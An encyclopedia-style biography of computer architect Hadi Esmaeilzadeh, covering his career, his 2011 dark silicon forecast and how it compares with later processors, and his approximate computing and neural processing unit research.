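# Hadi Esmaeilzadeh: career and research in computer architecture

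## Education, university posts, awards and collaborators

Hadi Esmaeilzadeh is a computer architect and a professor of computer science and engineering at the University of California San Diego (UC San Diego). He is best known as lead author of a 2011 study forecasting that power limits would end the gains from adding more processors to a chip. Much of his research since then explores ways to make up for the loss of those gains, first with small neural networks that replace pieces of ordinary code and later with hardware and compilers for machine learning.

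A computer architect plans how a processor works inside, including which operations the hardware offers, how many processing units share the chip, where data is stored between steps, and how much power each part may draw. Circuit designers turn that plan into transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. Programmers write software for the finished machine, mostly without thinking about the plan.

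They can ignore it because of the instruction set, the fixed list of basic commands that a processor can carry out, such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory. A compiler translates the program a person writes into a long string of these commands. Two processors with quite different circuits can run the same compiled program if they share an instruction set.

A core is a single processing unit. It fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out, stores the result and moves on to the next. Every program is a sequence of instructions, so a core can run any program, but this generality uses extra energy. Fetching and decoding the instruction to add two numbers can take far more energy than the addition. Around 2005, according to an early biography of Esmaeilzadeh from Georgia Tech (the Georgia Institute of Technology), designers hit power limits on making single processors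 faster and began to put several cores on a chip instead.

An accelerator is hardware that runs one class of computation faster or with less energy than a general-purpose core, and leaves everything else to that core. The extreme case is a fixed-function chip, whose designers wire its task into the circuits. It wastes very little because it has no instructions to fetch or decode, but its owner needs a new chip when the task changes. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) can be changed after manufacture. It contains small blocks of logic and switchable wiring, and the buyer can change the circuit by loading a new file that sets what each block computes and which wires connect. The switches take up room and slow the signals, so a design usually runs slower and needs more energy on an FPGA than in a fixed-function chip.

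The choice is awkward for machine learning because its methods can change faster than anyone can design chips for them. In UC San Diego's *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh Named Young Computer Architect for 2018* (2018), Esmaeilzadeh asked, "How do we bridge this gap between specialized hardware and these ever-evolving algorithms?" and said he had been focusing on this challenge.

### Tehran, Austin and Seattle

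Esmaeilzadeh dates his fascination with machine learning to his undergraduate years, when he encountered neural networks. He earned a master's degree in electrical and computer engineering at the University of Tehran, then went to the University of Texas at Austin to work under the computer architect Doug Burger. He earned a second master's degree there, in computer science.

A later Georgia Tech biography also credits him with a patent on "distributed predicate prediction". A predicate is a condition attached to an instruction, which takes effect only if the condition is true. With prediction, the processor guesses the condition early instead of waiting for it. This is a technique for making conventional processors faster, and in his 2011 study he expected that line of improvement to run short.

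Burger left Austin for Microsoft Research, and Esmaeilzadeh transferred to the University of Washington in Seattle. According to the university's computer science school, now called the Allen School (2018), Burger continued to advise him from Microsoft, jointly with the Washington professor Luis Ceze.

He finished in 2013 with a dissertation titled *Approximate Acceleration for a Post-Multicore Era*. The title names his two main subjects as a student. "Post-multicore" refers to the period after extra cores no longer bring worthwhile gains, and "approximate acceleration" refers to hardware that runs faster or uses less energy by allowing small errors in its results.

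Esmaeilzadeh's dissertation won the William Chan Memorial Dissertation Award, which commemorates a Washington graduate student who died in a car accident a week after defending his own thesis. The Allen School's *Ph.D. Student Recognition* says that the faculty nominate dissertations of exceptional merit from the past academic year and a small group of professors picks from the nominees. Esmaeilzadeh was the only winner for 2013, when the department had 23 doctoral graduates at its commencement. The award is local, but the school does not always give it, and there was no winner in 2016 or 2020.

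### Georgia Tech and UC San Diego

In autumn 2013 Esmaeilzadeh became an assistant professor in Georgia Tech's School of Computer Science, with an adjunct post in electrical and computer engineering. He was the first holder of the Catherine M. and James E. Allchin Early Career Professorship. The later Georgia Tech biography also lists him as founding director of the Alternative Computing Technologies (ACT) Lab, which he still leads.

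Both universities say the lab works across the "stack", meaning all the layers between an application and the transistors: programming language, compiler, operating system and processor design. Most researchers specialise in one of these. Esmaeilzadeh works across them because, he argues, hardware tuned to today's algorithm will go out of date, so the designer should start from the mathematics that many algorithms share and derive the other layers from it. In 2018 he called the results "algorithm-defined specialized computing stacks".

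He moved to UC San Diego in 2017. According to *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh*, a conference biography from Applied ML Days, the university gave him early tenure. He was an associate professor by the summer of 2018, five years after his doctorate. He also became associate director for industry research at the Center for Machine-Integrated Computing and Security, part of the university's engineering school.

In March 2019, UC San Diego made Esmaeilzadeh the first professor to hold its Halıcıoğlu Chair, which is for computer architecture. An endowment of $1 million permanently helps to fund the chairholder's scholarly work and graduate students (UC San Diego, *Computer Scientist Hadi Esmaeilzadeh Named Inaugural Holder of the Halıcıoğlu Chair*, 2019). The money came from an $18.5 million gift that Taner Halıcıoğlu, a former student, made to the department in 2013. Halıcıoğlu had joined Facebook in 2004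 and later returned to the department as a lecturer.

Esmaeilzadeh is a Professor in the Department of Computer Science and Engineering at UC San Diego, according to his faculty profile, *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh*. The *people* page of GeneSys, one of the lab's hardware projects, also lists him as holding the Halıcıoğlu Chair. The faculty profile gives his interests as computer architecture and "immersive machine intelligence", and the project page adds the philosophy and psychology of consciousness.

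### What the honours reward

Most of the distinctions fall into two groups, prizes for single papers and prizes for a young researcher's record.

*IEEE Micro*, a magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), publishes an annual issue of "Top Picks" from the year's computer architecture conferences. UW CSE, as the Washington department was then called, announced Esmaeilzadeh's third Top Pick in June 2013 and said that roughly ten papers were selected each year. Three selections in quick succession were unusual for someone who had not yet finished a doctorate.

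*Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, has a comparable section, Research Highlights, which brings selected papers to computer scientists outside the specialty. The section has included the 2011 forecast and a study measuring the power and performance of processors.

By the end of his time at Georgia Tech, he had four Top Picks and four Research Highlights. His UC San Diego profile lists the same totals, plus one honourable mention and one nomination. The profile includes no honour later than 2017, not even his chair, so the count may be out of date and doesn't show that he stopped winning paper prizes after the move. His early papers won enough honours to make his name. His paper prizes also include a Distinguished Paper Award at the 2016 International Symposium on High-Performance Computer Architecture.

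Esmaeilzadeh's main personal prize is the 2018 Young Computer Architect Award from the IEEE's Technical Committee on Computer Architecture (TCCA). The committee requires candidates to have received their doctorate within the past six years, and it expects to choose one winner a year, or two in exceptional cases. The award is presented at the International Symposium on Computer Architecture (ISCA).

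The Allen School's *Celebrating Seattle's sweep of this year's major awards in computer architecture* (2018) quotes the committee's citation, which honours his contributions to new architectures "especially in machine learning and approximate computing". The citation covers what he built in response to the 2011 forecast but does not mention the forecast itself, the work for which most people outside the field would know him. The award is the field's recognition of promise. At the same symposium, Susan Eggers, also of Washington, received the Eckert-Mauchly Award, which the Allen School calls the most prestigious honour in computer architecture.

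In 2017, Esmaeilzadeh received the Air Force Young Investigator Award, a research grant from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research for early-career scientists and engineers. Georgia Tech's College of Computing named him its outstanding junior faculty researcher the same year. Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm each gave him a research award in 2016, and Lockheed gave him one for inspirational young faculty. University pages list further awards from the first three companies but differ on the number and years.

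### Supervisors, co-authors and students

Burger supervised Esmaeilzadeh at two universities. He was also a co-author of the 2011 forecast and the 2012 paper that proposed the neural processing unit (NPU), an accelerator that runs a small neural network in place of a piece of ordinary code.

The forecast had three other authors: Karthikeyan Sankaralingam, a professor of computer architecture at the University of Wisconsin–Madison; Emily Blem, a doctoral student there; and Renée St. Amant of the University of Texas at Austin. The NPU paper, which came from work in Seattle, had two other authors, Ceze and Adrian Sampson. Sampson was a fellow graduate student who studied approximate computing, which accepts small errors to gain speed or save energy.

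Sampson approached that subject through programming languages. Hardware can allow errors safely only if the software identifies where they would do no harm, and Sampson has worked on ways to provide this information throughout his career. He won the William Chan award two years after Esmaeilzadeh did, for *Hardware and Software for Approximate Computing*.

Three of the four NPU authors, including Esmaeilzadeh, have won the Young Computer Architect Award. Ceze received it in 2013 (UW CSE, *CSE’s Luis Ceze wins IEEE TCCA Young Computer Architect Award*, 2013) and Sampson in 2021 (Allen School, *Ph.D. alumnus Adrian Sampson receives Young Computer Architect Award*, 2021). This suggests that architects regarded the group highly, though the three cases are hardly independent, since Ceze advised Esmaeilzadeh and all three share credit for the same paper.

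Esmaeilzadeh's co-authors at his own lab change as students graduate. In 2018 they included Divya Mahajan and Jacob Sacks, who worked with him on Robox, a system that speeds up robot control. UC San Diego lists the Robox paper among the department's ISCA papers for that year. *In-Storage Domain-Specific Acceleration for Serverless Computing*, a later paper by Mahapatra, Ghodrati and colleagues, is about moving computation into storage devices. It has seven authors from the lab besides Esmaeilzadeh, and its outside authors include Hardik Sharma of Google, Amir Yazdanbakhsh of Google DeepMind and Mohammad Alian of the University of Kansas.

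At least four of those seven have since left, all for companies that design chips, or the tools and systems around them:

- Soroush Ghodrati completed a doctorate and became a system architect at Apple.
- Sean Kinzer, whose subjects are compilers and specialised architectures, completed a doctorate and became a senior software engineer at Qualcomm.
- Lavanya Karthikeyan left with a master's degree for Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip design software.
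- Rohan Mahapatra still appears on the GeneSys page as a doctoral student, but the newer Microsoft's *Rohan Mahapatra* has him as a senior researcher working on the efficiency of AI infrastructure, with the doctorate finished.

Two more of the seven are Byung Hoon Ahn and Shu-Ting Wang. Ahn's dissertation under Esmaeilzadeh, *AI for Optimized Execution of AI*, is about making neural networks run efficiently. dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists Wang as first author of a 2024 paper on passing data between several accelerators. The GeneSys page lists the seventh, Hanyang Xu, as a doctoral student.

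Recent papers are the best guide to who works with Esmaeilzadeh now. *REASONING COMPILER* (Tang, Priebe and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS under the ACT Lab's name, describes a method that uses a language model to guide a compiler. Annabelle Sujun Tang is the first author, followed by Christopher Priebe and Mahapatra, who are credited with equal contributions. Priebe has been a doctoral student since 2022 and lists Esmaeilzadeh as advisor on a personal website. *MOSAIC* (Tang, Priebe and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the 2025 paper, divides the work among several language models. Tang and Priebe are again listed first, and the only other authors are Esmaeilzadeh and Lianhui Qin, also of UC San Diego, who also worked on the 2025 paper.

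## The dark silicon study and its forecast for 2024

Esmaeilzadeh became known for a forecast that starts from two rules about shrinking transistors. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals, every 18 months in Esmaeilzadeh's account. Dennard scaling, which the engineer Robert Dennard set out in 1974, explains why chips could gain transistors for so long without using more power.

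*Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2013), a magazine version of the 2011 study, quantifies both rules. Shrinking a transistor's length and width by about 30%, to 1/√2 of their previous values, halves its area, so twice as many fit on the chip. Each transistor also switches in 30% less time, which allows a 40% higher clock frequency.

A transistor's switching power is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is capacitance (the charge a transistor must move per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the frequency. Under Dennard's rule, C falls to 0.7 times its old value, V² falls to 0.5 times and f rises to 1.4 times. Each transistor therefore uses about half as much power, so a chip with twice as many transistors uses about the same total power.

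The voltage was the part that failed. Below a certain voltage, the threshold, a transistor switches off, and designers can lower the supply voltage only if they lower the threshold too. But some current leaks through a transistor even when it is off, and the leakage grows exponentially as the threshold drops. In older chips it was too small to matter. By the 90 nanometre (nm) generation, in the mid-2000s, it had become a serious drain, and a layer of insulation inside the transistor was also nearing its minimum thickness. (Manufacturers name each generation by a length, and smaller means newer.)

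If the voltage stays the same, C × f is 0.7 × 1.4, or about 1, so each transistor uses as much power as before. The chip has twice as many transistors, so it draws twice the power at full speed. If the cooling can't remove more heat, only half the chip can run at full speed, and only a quarter one generation later, with the rest left as dark silicon.

Esmaeilzadeh did not originate the idea of dark silicon. The term appears to come from Mike Muller, chief technology officer of the chip designer ARM, according to *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* (Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar, 2011). Venkatesh, Jack Sampson and colleagues had already described a "utilization wall" in *Conservation Cores* (2010), while working at UC San Diego, seven years before Esmaeilzadeh moved there.

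They used chip design software to estimate how much power a 300 mm² chip would draw if it consisted entirely of adding circuits running at full speed. The result was 455 W at 90 nm and 1,225 W at 45 nm. Under an 80 W limit, only 17.6% of the first chip and 6.5% of the second could run at once. A chip full of adders is an extreme case, since much of a real processor is memory, which draws less power. The calculation also didn't show how much the power limit would slow real programs.

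### How the 2011 model works

In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (2011), Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues asked whether processors in 2024 would be 32 times as fast as those of 2008, the speedup that five doublings between the 45 nm and 8 nm generations would give. They combined three models to answer this.

The device model estimates how transistors will improve. One version uses the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, a set of industry targets, and the other uses more cautious predictions by the Intel engineer Shekhar Borkar.

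The core model describes the best cores that designers knew how to build. The team gathered data on 152 real processors and fitted two curves to the most efficient of the 45 nm ones from Intel and AMD. Here q is a core's score on a standard speed test, P is its power in watts and A is its area in square millimetres:

P(q) = 0.0002q³ + 0.0009q² + 0.3859q − 0.0301

A(q) = 0.0152q² + 0.0265q + 7.4393

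By these formulas, a core's power and area grow faster than its performance. Doubling its score from 20 to 40 triples its power, from about 10 W to 30 W, and raises its area from 14 mm² to 33 mm².

The multicore model then fills a chip with such cores. It allows them 125 W and 111 mm² in total, which is what the four cores of an Intel Nehalem processor used at 45 nm, leaving out the large caches (fast memory on the chip). In the simplest layout, where all the cores are alike, the number that fits is

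N = min(111 / A(q), 125 / P(q))

Whichever budget runs out first sets the limit. At 45 nm that is usually area: there is room for about eight cores scoring 20, and power for nearly thirteen. The speedup is then

Speedup = 1 / [(1 − f)/S + f/(N × S)]

where S is the speed of one core relative to the baseline core and f is the fraction of the program that can run in parallel. This is a form of Amdahl's law. The remaining fraction, 1 − f, runs on one core however many the chip has. If f is 0.9 and the cores are no faster than before, the speedup can never reach 10.

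That formula gives only a rough ceiling. For its main results, the team also estimated the time cores spend waiting for memory, then tried 100 core designs in each of eight chip layouts. Some layouts resembled ordinary processors and others graphics chips, and some mixed one large core with many small ones. The test programs were the 12 in PARSEC, a collection of highly parallel software that includes video encoding, image search and option pricing. The results are meant to be upper limits, because the team chose the best chip for each program and the model ignored the time parallel tasks lose coordinating with each other.

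### A worked example at 8 nm

The study projects how one core from Intel's Core 2 Duo T9900 would scale from 45 nm to 8 nm. At 45 nm, the core ran at 3.06 GHz, drew 15.63 W and covered 22.3 mm². Based on the roadmap's figures, the 8 nm version would run at 11.78 GHz, draw 1.88 W and cover 0.71 mm².

The authors divide the power budget of 125 W by 1.88 W per core to get about 67 cores. They don't report a dark fraction from this calculation, but one can be worked out from their figures. At 0.71 mm² per core, the 111 mm² area has room for about 156 cores. The power budget supports only 67 of them, so about 57% of the area is dark.

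Esmaeilzadeh and his co-authors recognized that a processor speed of nearly 12 GHz was far-fetched, and wrote that there was "consensus that such power efficiency is unlikely".

### What the study found

Based on the roadmap's figures, 21% of the area for cores would be dark at 22 nm and more than half at 8 nm. The table gives the forecasts for 8 nm relative to 45 nm.

| | Industry roadmap | Conservative version |
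|---|---|---|
| Clock frequency | 3.85× | 1.34× |
| Power of a given core | 12% | 22% |
| Average speedup | 7.9× | 3.7× |
| 32 minus the speedup | 24 | 28 |
| 32 divided by the speedup | 4.1 | 8.6 |

The abstract describes the shortfall as "a nearly 24-fold gap", and Esmaeilzadeh later repeated the figure as "24x". This is misleading because 24 is the difference between the target of 32 and the forecast of 7.9. The forecast chip is about four times slower than the target.

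The 2011 paper dates the 8 nm generation to 2024 on the roadmap's schedule and 2018 on the conservative one. The 2013 version uses 2018 for both, so the same 7.9× increase appears as growth of 16% a year in the 2011 paper and 23% in the 2013 version.

To find out how much of the shortfall came from power, the team relaxed one limit at a time at 8 nm. They first kept power at 125 W and assumed that 99% of each program was parallel. Most programs then reached a speedup of only about 15×, or 6.3× at best on the conservative figures. Next, the team left the programs unchanged and raised the power to as much as 500 W. Eight of the 12 programs still sped up by no more than 10× because they didn't have enough parallel work to keep more cores busy.

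Power alone would have kept chips well short of 32×, but for most of these programs lack of parallelism was the tighter limit. The model stopped adding cores once doubling their number brought less than a 10% gain, and it counted all the leftover area as dark. The "more than 50%" figure therefore includes area that the power budget could have supplied but the software couldn't use. Esmaeilzadeh usually defines dark silicon more narrowly than the study measured it, as the part of a chip that must stay off because of power.

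Beyond a few dozen cores, adding more produced little extra speedup. In the 2013 version, with the roadmap's figures, the best single chip for the whole collection had 442 cores, but 35 cores were enough for 90% of its speedup.

Nvidia was already selling a graphics chip with 512 cores, far more than the model recommended for the other programs. To try to explain the difference, Esmaeilzadeh and his coauthors ran the model on ray tracing, which computes an image by following rays of light, each largely independent of the others. The model's best chip for this program had 4,864 cores, and only 8% of its area was dark.

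### Rated power and measured power

The forecast took each processor's power from its manufacturer's rating, which is the heat its cooling must be able to remove. The same year, Esmaeilzadeh led a separate study, *Looking Back on the Language and Hardware Revolutions* (Esmaeilzadeh, Cao et al., 2011), that measured how much power chips actually draw. He and his colleagues put a current sensor on the supply line of each of eight Intel processors released between 2003 and 2010, and ran 61 test programs on them.

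Every chip drew less power than its rating, and how much it drew depended heavily on the program. A Nehalem chip rated at 130 W drew 23 W on one program and 89 W on another. Two other chips, both rated at 65 W, differed in measured power by 40–50%. Switching on a second core raised energy use by 12% on one processor and lowered it by 9% on another.

This makes the forecast's power curve look less exact than its four decimal places imply. It probably doesn't overturn the result, because the 125 W budget and the cores' power figures came from the same kind of rating, so an error common to both would largely cancel out.

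### The economic argument

Esmaeilzadeh thought the real danger was economic. He explained why in *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon*, a 2013 interview with Luke Muehlhauser for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI.

He said people buy new computers because they are better than the old ones, whereas they buy paper towels because they have run out. Those computer purchases pay for the next generation of chip factories, which make still better computers. The cost of computing power had fallen from about $5,000 for a million instructions per second in 1971 to about 4 cents. If new transistors have to stay dark, they bring little improvement, and nobody can justify the cost of developing them. Computing would become "an industry of replacement", and Moore's law would stop for lack of money before it reached any physical limit.

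Muehlhauser asked whether anyone in the industry rejected the analysis. Esmaeilzadeh said some people had found it too pessimistic, but device physicists had confirmed how bad the transistor problem was. His group's early measurements suggested the projections had been too optimistic, if anything. He also pointed to the paper's more than 200 citations, though these are evidence of attention rather than accuracy. He added, "I think time will tell us."

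He favoured approximate computing and specialised hardware for the nearer future. When asked what might follow silicon, he said he would like to see computers made from living nerve tissue, and machines that combine digital circuits with analog ones, which compute with continuous physical quantities such as voltage. He gave no evidence that either would work at scale. The conversation was about hardware, and he gave no date for advanced AI.

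### The case for slower cores

Bin Sohail and colleagues at Purdue University accepted that power was limited but argued that all the cores could stay on if they ran more slowly.

The 2011 study had ruled out lowering a core's clock speed alone because lowering its voltage as well saves more power. The Purdue group replied that voltage had nearly stopped falling, so designers would soon be able to lower only the clock speed. A slower clock also reduces performance less than one might expect, because processors spend so much time waiting for memory.

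If a program spends 80% of its time waiting, halving the clock speed doubles only the other 20%, so the program takes 1.2 times as long. If the core's power also halves, the power saved can run a second core, and the two slow cores together do about 1.7 times the work of the fast one.

In the group's simulations of an 11 nm chip, 64 cores at 0.89 GHz outperformed 16 cores at 4.16 GHz by 81% on programs that use memory heavily. The two performed about equally on programs that mostly calculate. A program with little parallel work would run slower on the 64-core chip, though the group considered such programs unimportant for servers.

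This is a good objection to dark silicon as a design, but a much weaker one to the forecast of disappointing speed. Even with every core running, the slowed chip remained well behind one with unlimited power. In the 2013 version, Esmaeilzadeh's team also wrote that they did not advocate dark chips, and that "in our view smaller chips are more likely".

### The forecast against later chips

The 2011 paper raised the possibility that the multicore era would end in 2014 and that Moore's law might end for economic reasons within three to five years. Core counts kept growing. In a set of slides, the computer architect John Hennessy (2020) dated the multicore era to 2005–2017 and repeated the warning that further scaling would leave cores turned off.

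In October 2024, AMD launched the EPYC 9965, a server processor with 192 cores. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes it on a 3 nm process, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD EPYC 'Turin' 9005 Series*, so the industry had also kept paying for new generations well past 8 nm (though process names no longer correspond to any real length on the chip). The 2013 paper defined the multicore era as the period in which core counts grow appreciably, and by that definition the era was still under way, at least in servers.

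All 192 cores can work at once, at a speed AMD lists as 3.35 GHz, compared with a maximum of 3.7 GHz. This is closer to the Purdue group's proposal of slower cores than to a chip with half its cores off, though the cores run much faster than the group proposed.

The main reason is that AMD did not keep to the old power budget. The EPYC 9965 is rated at 500 W, and the 144-core and 160-core models in AMD's data sheet are rated at 390 W. The fastest Nehalem chip in the 2011 study was rated at 130 W. Power per core, including each core's share of the caches and connections, has fallen from about 32 W to 2.6 W. At that rate, 130 W would run 50 cores. The study's forecast for the typical best chip of this kind was fewer than 64 cores, which looks quite reasonable for a fixed power budget.

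The study's assumption of a single chip of constant size no longer holds either, since AMD assembles the EPYC from several smaller chips in one package.

Clock speeds have been closer to the conservative version of the forecast. A 3.2 GHz Nehalem core would have reached about 12 GHz under the roadmap's figures and 4.3 GHz under Borkar's. The fastest AMD processor in the EPYC 9965's family runs at 5 GHz.

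The 7.9× figure concerns how fast particular programs finish, so a proper test would run PARSEC on both generations of chip. Core counts and clock speeds alone can't settle whether it was right. The study's own formula implies that going from four cores to 192 of equal speed makes a program that is 90% parallel only 3.1 times as fast, and one that is 99% parallel 17 times as fast. Real gains are larger to the extent that each core has also improved.

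Servers avoid much of this problem because they can run a separate customer's job on each core, so no single program has to use all 192. The authors said in 2013 that they had not studied server software directly, but they expected dark silicon there too wherever less than 99% of the work was parallel.

Dark silicon has become ordinary in phones and laptops. Designers fill the area with accelerators and switch each on only when a program needs it. *Sustainable Hardware Specialization* (Dangi, Bandara and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of accelerators in Apple's phone chips that found fewer than 10 in 2010 and more than 40 in 2018. Typically only a handful run at once. The paper still treats dark silicon as a basic condition of chip design, and it criticizes the environmental harm of manufacturing all this idle circuitry.

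AI chips depart furthest from the study's assumptions. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, draws up to 700 W and measures 814 mm². Its 2024 successor, Blackwell, joins two chips, each about as large as manufacturing equipment can print. Neither runs general-purpose software. A neural network consists mostly of multiplications and additions that can run in parallel, so it is much more like the ray-tracing program, with its 4,864 cores, than like most of PARSEC.

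## Neural networks as substitutes for ordinary code

Esmaeilzadeh's first response to the power limits he had forecast was approximate computing, which deliberately accepts small errors. His doctoral dissertation, *Approximate Acceleration for a Post Multicore Era* (2013), described four classes of program that can tolerate such errors. Programs that read sensors start from noisy data, so a little more noise makes little difference. Programs that produce images or sound only have to look or sound right to people. A web search has many acceptable answers, and so do many machine learning tasks. Programs that analyse data or look for an optimum often improve their answers over repeated rounds, so later rounds can correct an early mistake.

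Designers ordinarily trade speed against energy. Lowering a chip's voltage and clock frequency, for example, saves energy but makes programs take longer. On a graph of speed and energy use, the best available designs form a curve, along which improving one worsens the other. Esmaeilzadeh proposed adding error as a third axis. The curve then becomes a surface, and a designer can increase speed and save energy by giving up some accuracy.

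No program tolerates errors everywhere. A program that draws images can get a pixel slightly wrong without harm, but it can crash if a memory address is slightly wrong. The dissertation presents two designs that confine errors to places where they do no harm. One is a processor that runs individual instructions imprecisely, and the other is the NPU, which replaces whole functions.

### A processor with imprecise instructions

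*Architecture Support for Disciplined Approximate Programming* (Esmaeilzadeh, Sampson and colleagues, 2012) calls the processor Truffle. Truffle depends on a language such as EnerJ, an extension of Java that Sampson had helped design. The programmer labels the data that may be imprecise, and the compiler checks that this data can't affect the rest of the program unless the programmer explicitly allows it.

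The compiler passes the labels to the hardware through new instructions. An ordinary ADD instruction must produce the sum of two numbers. Its approximate version, ADD.a, usually produces a value close to the sum, but the processor guarantees nothing about that value. It does guarantee that ADD.a changes only the register meant for the result. Memory addresses and the order of instructions always stay exact.

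Truffle runs its precise circuits at 1.5 V and its approximate ones at a lower voltage, down to 0.75 V in the team's tests. Halving the voltage cuts the switching energy to a quarter but risks bit errors.

The team modelled the design's energy use on nine programs. It ranged from 5% more than an ordinary processor's to 43% less. A ray tracer saved the most energy because 98% of its floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with fractions) could be approximate. A program that fills in regions of an image saved about 5% because 20% of its instructions were approximate.

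The researchers studied the loss of quality in separate experiments, flipping bits at random with chosen probabilities. The real pattern of errors at low voltage depends heavily on the details of the chip, so these experiments do not establish exactly how much quality is lost at the 43% saving.

Truffle also left much of the processor's energy use unchanged, because the processor has to fetch and decode even approximate instructions exactly. In *Addressing Dark Silicon Challenges with Disciplined Approximate Computing*, Esmaeilzadeh, Sampson and colleagues gave this as their reason for turning to accelerators, which could avoid those steps.

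### Training a network to imitate a function

Later in 2012, *Neural Acceleration for General-Purpose Approximate Programs* (Esmaeilzadeh, Sampson and colleagues) introduced the NPU and the term "Parrot transformation" for training a small neural network to replace a function.

Such a network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs xᵢ by learned weights wᵢ, adds the products, and passes the total through an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

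y = sigmoid(Σ xᵢwᵢ)

The paper's main example is a program that finds edges in a picture. For each pixel, a function called the Sobel filter takes the brightness of a 3 × 3 block of pixels and returns one number, which measures how sharply the brightness changes there. The transformation has four steps:

1. **Marking.** The programmer marks the Sobel function as safe to approximate. A suitable function runs often, tolerates error, has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, and affects nothing except its outputs. The code that locates each pixel in memory stays unmarked.
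2. **Recording.** The compiler adds probes to the function and runs the program on sample data. A single 512 × 512 image provides 262,144 examples of inputs with their correct outputs.
3. **Training.** The compiler trains networks of up to 30 different shapes on 70% of the examples and tests them on the remaining 30%. It looks for the most accurate network and, as a second priority, the fastest.
4. **Replacement.** The compiler removes each call to the function. In its place it puts instructions that send the nine brightness values to the NPU and collect the answer.

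For the Sobel filter, the compiler chose a network with nine inputs, eight neurons in the middle layer and one output neuron. Running the network takes 9 × 8 + 8 × 1 = 80 multiplications, while the original function compiles to 88 instructions.

The network therefore saves little arithmetic. The gain comes from the hardware, which doesn't have to fetch or decode instructions for each multiplication. The NPU's eight processing engines share the 80 multiplications and return an answer in 20 clock cycles. When the team ran the same networks in software instead, every program slowed down, by factors of 4.5 to 74.

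The compiler can translate many different functions into neural networks, so one NPU can run them all by loading new weights and a new layout for each.

### Results on six programs

The team simulated a processor similar to Intel's Penryn with an NPU attached, clock cycle by clock cycle, rather than building a chip. They estimated its energy use at 45 nm. In each of six programs, they replaced one function with a neural network and tested the result on data not used in training.

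| Program | Network | Speedup | Energy saving | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier transform (signal processing) | 1→4→4→2 | 3.6× | 3.1× | 7.2% |
| Joint angles for a robot arm | 2→8→2 | 11.1× | 21.1× | 7.5% |
| Triangle intersection for 3D games | 18→32→8→2 | 1.7× | 2.3× | 7.3% |
| JPEG image compression | 64→16→64 | 1.6× | 2.1× | 9.6% |
| K-means clustering of image colours | 6→8→4→1 | 0.8× | about 1× | 6.2% |
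| Sobel edge detection | 9→8→1 | 1.9× | 2.2× | 3.4% |
| Average (geometric mean) | | 2.3× | 3.0× | |

The averages owe a lot to the robot arm. Without it, the mean speedup would be 1.7× and the mean energy saving about 2×.

The error percentages also measure different things. The 3.4% for edge detection is an average difference between two images, which a viewer might not notice. The 7.3% for the triangle program is the share of wrong answers to a yes-or-no question, which in a game would mean misjudging about one possible collision in 14.

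### Why the gains vary so much

An NPU speeds up only the function it replaces, so Amdahl's law limits the program's overall speedup, just as it does when only part of a program can run in parallel.

The researchers also simulated a hypothetical NPU that computes its answers instantly. It would make edge detection 2.46 times as fast, which implies that the work it removes took about 59% of the running time. The realistic NPU did this work about five times as fast as the core. With the other 41% unchanged, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.41 + 0.59/5), which matches the observed 1.9×.

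The robot arm program is close to ideal because the replaced function makes up nearly all of it. The program sends two coordinates to the NPU and gets two joint angles back, and the core runs 94% fewer instructions.

At the other extreme, even the imaginary NPU would make K-means only 1.2 times as fast. Its function has just 26 instructions, mostly arithmetic, and the network that imitates it needs 84 multiplications, so the program ran slower than before.

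The NPU's distance from the core also affects the speedup. The NPU sits next to the core's circuits and exchanges data with it in one clock cycle. When the team raised this delay to 16 cycles each way, the robot arm program's speedup fell from 11.1× to 6.9×, while the speedup for JPEG compression, which makes fewer and longer calls to the NPU, hardly changed.

### Controlling the errors

Even with an average error of a few per cent, a single result could be much less accurate. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues acknowledged that they could not guarantee a limit on the error without trying every possible input. They suggested predicting which calls would produce large errors and running the original code for those.

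Esmaeilzadeh's lab at Georgia Tech later built MITHRA, a system based on this principle (Mahajan, Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues, 2016, *Towards Statistical Guarantees in Controlling Quality Tradeoffs for Approximate Acceleration*). A small hardware classifier checks the inputs to each call and predicts whether the accelerator's error would exceed a threshold. If it predicts that the error would, the core runs the original function instead.

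The compiler finds the threshold by trial. It runs the program on many sample data sets, computing each call both ways and using the exact answer wherever the error is above the threshold. It then counts how many final outputs meet the programmer's quality target. It lowers the threshold if too few do and raises it if more than enough do. A standard statistical formula, the Clopper–Pearson method, converts the count into a minimum success rate for new data at a chosen level of confidence.

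MITHRA kept the loss of quality within 5% on 90% of new data sets, with 95% confidence, while providing a 2.5× speedup and a 2.6× energy saving. A classifier that predicted every error perfectly would have been only 26% faster.

This guarantee is an improvement on an average alone, but it applies only to a program's final output, not to each call, and up to a tenth of data sets may still miss the target. It also assumes that future data will resemble the samples. It might be good enough for processing photographs, but hardly for controlling a car's brakes.

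### The work left to the programmer

The programmer still has to know which functions are safe to approximate and supply representative training data. A mistake in either can go unnoticed until the program receives an unusual input. In 2012, the NPU team suggested that a compiler could use EnerJ's labels to find suitable code automatically, since any block that affects only approximate data is a candidate. Someone would still have to label the data.

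The lab's later designs still placed this burden on the programmer. The 2014 analog accelerator used the same kind of marking, with the keyword "approximable". With MITHRA, the programmer must also define how to measure quality and decide how much quality the program can lose.

### Analog versions

A neuron's arithmetic suits analog circuits well. If an electric current represents an input and a resistance represents a weight, the voltage across the resistor is their product. Currents that meet at a junction add up without extra circuitry. An analog circuit's output also levels off near the limits of its range, producing a curve much like the sigmoid.

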